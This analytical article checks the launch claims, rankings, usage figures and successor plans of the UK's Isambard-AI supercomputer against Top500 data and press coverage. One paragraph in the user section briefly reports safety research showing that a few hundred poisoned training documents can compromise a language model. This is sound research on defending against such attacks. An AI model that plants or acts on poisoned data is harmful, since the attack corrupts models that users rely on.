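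ServerNews interprets the same figures as a sign that the supercomputer market has matured, with stable leaders and few newcomers. That may be true of the public laboratories and universities that have always filled the list, but it can't be true of computing as a whole. 翁 cites the research group Epoch AI's estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that the installed total now equals more than 15 million H100s. The combined Linpack speed of all 500 machines grew by only 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, to 19.57 exaflop/s. The hardware is still selling, so the organisers' explanation fits better.

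By a rough calculation, the Top500 list misses most of the world's AI computing. Matching the combined speed of all 500 machines would take about 455,000 GH200s running at Isambard-AI's Linpack speed per superchip, or about 3% of Epoch AI's total. The comparison is loose, because many listed machines have no GPUs and Epoch AI counts capacity for AI work, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Isambard-AI provides 1.1% of the combined speed on the November 2026 list, and its 5,448 GPUs provide less than 0.04% of the world's AI computing.

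## What was claimed for the machine, and how the claims hold up

At the launch on 17 July 2025, ministers, the university and the suppliers compared Isambard-AI with other machines in half a dozen ways. The evidence at the time supported the claim that it was the "most powerful in the UK", but the claim that it was "more than 10x faster" than the next British machine was wrong. The UK returned to the "global top 10" only if company machines are left out, and that ended in November 2026. The promise of access for researchers and small companies has held up well so far, although most of the evidence comes from the machine's operator and its users.

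### The most powerful machine in the UK

In the University of Bristol's launch release, Peter Kyle called Isambard-AI "the most powerful computer system in the country". The June 2025 Top500 list supports his claim. The second-fastest British machine on the list was Njoerd, a commercial cluster in London, which ranked 26th according to its German owner, Northern Data (2025). TOP500's *Njoerd* gives its Linpack speed as 78.2 petaflop/s, compared with 216.5 for Isambard-AI. The third British machine ranked 63rd, according to TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*.

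The two machines can also be compared on AI work, using the 273,280 cores listed in Njoerd's entry. A server with two 32-core processors and eight H100s counts as 1,120 cores, so Njoerd has 244 servers and 1,952 GPUs. At 3,958 teraflop/s per GPU, the value used for Isambard-AI's headline figure, Njoerd reaches 7.7 AI exaflops. Isambard-AI is about 2.8 times as fast, both on this measure and on the Top500 benchmark.

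A company cluster not on the Top500 list could still have been larger in July 2025. It would have needed about 5,500 H100s, and no company appears to have announced one of that size in the UK by then.

In December 2026 Isambard-AI is still the highest British entry on the Top500. Sunrise, one of the newer British machines, at Culham in Oxfordshire, has a sixth of its speed, at 34.8 petaflop/s in TOP500's records. But the claim that Isambard-AI is the UK's most powerful supercomputer is much less secure when machines outside the list are included. *UK's Most Powerful Supercomputer, the Isambard-AI, Goes Live* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Nvidia had promised two cloud companies thousands of GPUs as part of its UK commitments. A cluster of newer chips needs fewer than Isambard-AI's 5,448 to match it. The UK government also expects, in its Compute Roadmap, that private companies will own the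 vast majority of the country's computing capacity. "Most powerful public supercomputer in the UK" would be a safer description now.

In May 2024, when only phase 1 existed, Labmate Online's *Powerful supercomputer to advance AI research in UK* (2024) reported that Isambard-AI had been "announced as" the UK's fastest supercomputer. The claim was premature, because phase 1's 168 superchips had a peak of about 0.7 AI exaflops, compared with about 2 for Dawn in Cambridge.

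### Ten times the next-fastest, and more than all the others combined

Nvidia's launch announcement made both of these claims. Njoerd disproves the first. Nvidia might have been expected to know about Njoerd, since the cluster uses Nvidia GPUs and had been on the list for a month by then.

The tenfold figure probably comes from a comparison with Dawn. Dawn provides about 2 of the two machines' combined 23 AI exaflops, so Isambard-AI is roughly ten times as fast. Nvidia's claim would have been fair if limited to the AI Research Resource. TechRadar's *Nvidia is powering the UK's fastest supercomputer yet* repeated it, and The Next Web's *Britain just launched its top supercomputer. Here’s how it ranks globally* (2025) made it worse by naming Njoerd as the machine that Isambard-AI beat tenfold.

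The claim that Isambard-AI has "more computing power than all other U.K. supercomputers combined" is probably true of the machines on the Top500. With Njoerd already counted, the other British entries would have needed another 138 petaflop/s between them to disprove it. They all ranked 63rd or lower, and Sunrise ranked only 67th a year later with 34.8 petaflop/s, so each probably had less than 35. Reaching 138 would have taken at least four machines close to that limit, or more small ones.

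The claim is less certain for AI computing. Njoerd and Dawn had nearly 10 AI exaflops between them, so another 3,000 H100s anywhere in the country would have made the claim false. Cloud companies and AI firms that never submit a Linpack score could easily have owned that many.

UKTN's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer goes live* quotes a stronger claim from Evelyn Welch, Bristol's vice-chancellor, who said the machine would expand the UK's compute capacity "fivefold". That would be right only if all other computers in the country totalled about 54 petaflop/s on Linpack, or 5.4 AI exaflops, but Njoerd alone exceeded both figures. Welch may have meant public research computing, for which a fivefold increase is plausible.

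### The global top ten

In a press release quoted by TechFinitive, the government announced the UK's return to the "global top 10 for public supercomputing", its best ranking since 2002. The version on the government's website doesn't contain that sentence, so it may have been only in a version for journalists. Isambard-AI was 11th on the Top500 list, so the claim depends on counting only public supercomputers.

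Meuer and colleagues label each machine on their list by type of owner. Removing the ones marked "Industry" gives the ranks below.

| List | Overall rank | Company machines above it | Rank without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 11th | Eagle, HPC6 | 9th |
| November 2025 | 11th | Eagle, HPC6 | 9th |
| June 2026 | 13th | HPC7, Eagle, HPC6 | 10th |
| November 2026 | 15th | HPC7, Eagle, HPC6 | 12th |

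The government's claim was therefore correct by its own criteria in July 2025. Leaving out Eni's machines is reasonable when comparing what countries offer their researchers, because Eni is an oil company and bought them for its own work. But the UK kept its place for only three lists, until HANGANG and Lux, both public machines, displaced it in November 2026.

The claim of "best ranking since 2002" also holds only if public machines alone are counted. HPCx, a national research machine at Daresbury in Cheshire, ranked ninth in November 2002, and the Met Office's Cray ranked 11th in November 2016. Isambard-AI also ranked 11th on the full list, but it was ninth among public machines, above the Met Office's Cray and level with HPCx. A computer at the European weather centre in Reading ranked higher than all three, at sixth in June 2004. The government presumably didn't count it because it served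 an organisation of many countries.

The University of Bristol's claim to have the sixth-fastest supercomputer in Europe was correct in June 2025, when the machine ranked fifth among public ones. Its later claim, in *Bristol is home to the world’s fastest university-based supercomputer*, to have the world's most powerful university supercomputer is harder to defend. The Swiss centre that runs Alps is part of ETH Zurich, a university, and Alps is twice as fast. Leonardo's operator, CINECA, is a consortium made up largely of Italian universities, and the Top500 lists Leonardo as "Academic". The narrower claim that Isambard-AI is the fastest supercomputer a university runs on its own campus or under its own name may be true.

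### Closing the gap with competitors

Kyle said that Isambard-AI "doesn't just close the gap with our international competitors" but takes the UK to the forefront of AI discovery. The fairest way to compare it with other public machines is to count superchips in systems that use the same kind, because the ratio is then the same at any numerical precision. Isambard-AI has 5,448, while Switzerland's Alps used 10,400 and Germany's JUPITER used about 23,500 for its Linpack run. The UK previously had fewer than 1,000 A100s for all public researchers, so Isambard-AI brought it much closer to both countries, but Germany still had more than four times as many superchips in one machine.

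The gap with companies is far wider. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2026), reports that one company, Anthropic, has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. The Compute Roadmap says that the largest cloud companies had committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025, about a thousand times the price of Isambard-AI.

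The roadmap's case for a public machine doesn't depend on matching them. It argues that a country needs some computing under its own control to protect sensitive data, direct capacity to national priorities and cope if foreign supply is interrupted. It also guarantees the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) computing time to test advanced models independently.

The argument about supply grew stronger in June 2026 when, Olson writes, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that with a smaller machine "you can still build something that's good enough." Cosine, a startup that uses the centre, is training a language model partly on UK data. It plans to offer the model to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers, which could run it on their own servers.

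One objection is that a British bank can already download a capable Chinese model for free. Olson replies that the bank gets a say in what a domestic model learns to do, and that Isambard-AI also supports research with no commercial sponsor. The second point is stronger, because a bank can also adapt a downloaded model to its own needs. The machine's independence is also limited, because it runs on American chips made in Taiwan.

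McIntosh-Smith's claim is reasonable for a model that summarises a bank's internal reports. It is also much more modest than Kyle's, because a machine can be good enough for many jobs while the gap with the leading companies keeps growing.

### How the press handled the figures

The Next Web gave the most useful numbers. It explained what a petaflop is, reported Isambard-AI's measured speed and theoretical peak, and compared them with El Capitan's score. Its mistake about Njoerd is odd, because the article otherwise used the Top500 carefully.

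TechFinitive printed the top 11 machines just below the government's top-ten claim, so readers could see the discrepancy. It also noted that the energy-efficiency ranking was for phase 1. But it gave both 21 exaflops and 216.5 petaflop/s without explaining why the first is about a hundred times the second.

Jackson defined an exaflop and compared it with a smartphone's trillions of operations per second, but didn't mention numerical precision. The article also says that the UK had 1.3% of global computing capacity in 2022 and that the government aims to increase this twentyfold by 2030, which would bring it to 26%. But the twentyfold target is only for the AI Research Resource.

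Other outlets mostly repeated what they were sent. insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) reprinted passages of Bristol's release word for word. UKTN repeated the top-ten claim but dated the previous best ranking to 2022 instead of 2002, which shortened the apparent gap from 23 years to three.

Even the university has mixed up the two measures, crediting Isambard-AI with "over 200 petaflops of AI performance" on its page about the fastest university supercomputer. That figure is the Linpack speed, and it understates the advertised AI figure by a factor of 100.

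### Who used it in the first year

The government promised researchers, public bodies and smaller companies access to the machine. In February 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, confirmed that access was free for all three groups (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Olson, about three quarters of the computing time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones.

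The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year. These are the operator's own totals, and they measure how widely it shared the machine, not how much each project achieved. If all 1,000 projects had run throughout the year, each would have had an average of five superchips. Newcomers can request 10,000 GPU hours for three months, which also comes to about five GPUs running continuously. Some projects get far more, but for most users access to a small part of the machine matters more than its total power.

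Demand grew quickly. In the first half of 2025, users took up about a sixth of the time available on phase 1. By December 2026, Olson reports, the full machine was running at more than 90% of capacity, with the rest kept free to prevent long queues. This figure is most likely the share of nodes that jobs occupy. It doesn't measure how efficiently those jobs run, because a GPU counts as busy even when a training job reaches only a fifth of the GPU's peak speed.

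Some applicants have asked for ten times as much computing time as was available. Free access inflates these requests, because applicants don't pay for extra hours. McIntosh-Smith's reason for not charging is that some socially valuable projects would lose time to users who could pay.

#### The user survey and the official evaluation

Olson also cites a survey from May 2026 in which 87% of users said they were doing work that would have been impossible without the free access. Olson doesn't say in the column who ran the survey, how many people answered or how the question was worded. Users have a reason to stress how much they need a free service, and a survey of users leaves out anyone whose application failed. The result is still believable for academics, because even at £1 per GPU hour, a newcomer's allocation would cost £10,000.

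The government commissioned a fuller evaluation from the consultants London Economics. It covers the set-up and early operation of both Isambard-AI and Dawn. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, summarises its main results:

- Researchers at 43 UK universities were responsible for 414 projects.
- The vast majority of surveyed users said that the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access.
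- About two fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services.
- Capacity was sufficient to meet demand during the period studied, although signs of a shortage were starting to appear.

The project count is the most reliable of these because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The two-fifths figure is weaker because users judged their own results, and "innovations, products or services" can cover anything from new research code to something on sale. A survey of users also can't show what the same people would have achieved on rented cloud computers. That would take a comparison with similar applicants who were turned down, and the oversubscribed calls should have produced many.

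The evaluation found that capacity was sufficient, while Bristol says that every call for access was oversubscribed. These can both be true, because each call offers a fixed amount of time, and applicants can request more than that while other parts of the machine are idle. The evaluation also covered an early period, before the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that backs British AI companies, began giving its startups large allocations.

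A companion report estimates that the UK's spending on AI computing will return £6 for every £1. The estimate covers public investment in general, and most of the benefits it counts must still be to come, so Isambard-AI's first year can't confirm it.

#### What users did with it

Individual projects give more direct evidence. The AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the text a language model learns from. According to the University of Bristol's account of the first year, a few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than the researchers had expected. Another AI Security Institute project examined how descriptions of AI in the training data affect a model's later behaviour.

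A team led from University College London trained language models that support Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. The company Prima Mente is using NHS blood test data to model the earliest stages of Alzheimer's disease. McIntosh-Smith says that nobody could train a large language model from scratch in the UK before Isambard-AI. This is probably an overstatement, because Njoerd and other commercial clusters existed, though few academics could have paid for them.

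### The machines planned to follow it

A machine planned for Edinburgh, which will serve scientific simulation as well as AI, will probably replace Isambard-AI as Britain's fastest supercomputer on the Linpack benchmark. The Compute Roadmap sets aside up to £750m for it, gives 2027 as its opening date and says it would rank among the top five supercomputers "of today", meaning July 2025. That would take more than 561 petaflop/s, or 2.6 times Isambard-AI's speed. The same score would have ranked only seventh in November 2026, because LineShine and HPC7 entered the top ten above it in June and TOP500 (2026) reports no change there since.

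Under the roadmap, the AI Research Resource would use both new supercomputers and rented cloud capacity, with annual spending of more than £300m by 2029. Some of the 420 AI exaflops promised for 2030 may therefore come from computers that the government doesn't own.

Salmon's article also covers a study of future demand by Technopolis, another consultancy, but the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Technopolis puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and says that national facilities meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced computing. That would be about 5 billion hours even at the lower estimate, but Isambard-AI and Dawn together have about 6,500 GPUs, which could supply at most 57 million hours a year. The 15% more likely describes the survey's respondents, among whom Technopolis says users of national facilities were probably over-represented.

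Bristol wants to build a larger machine in the field opposite the present one. Olson reports that the university has secured ten times as much electrical power for it, which would be about 50 MW, but is still looking for the money. LineShine, the fastest machine on the Top500, drew 42 MW during its Linpack run.
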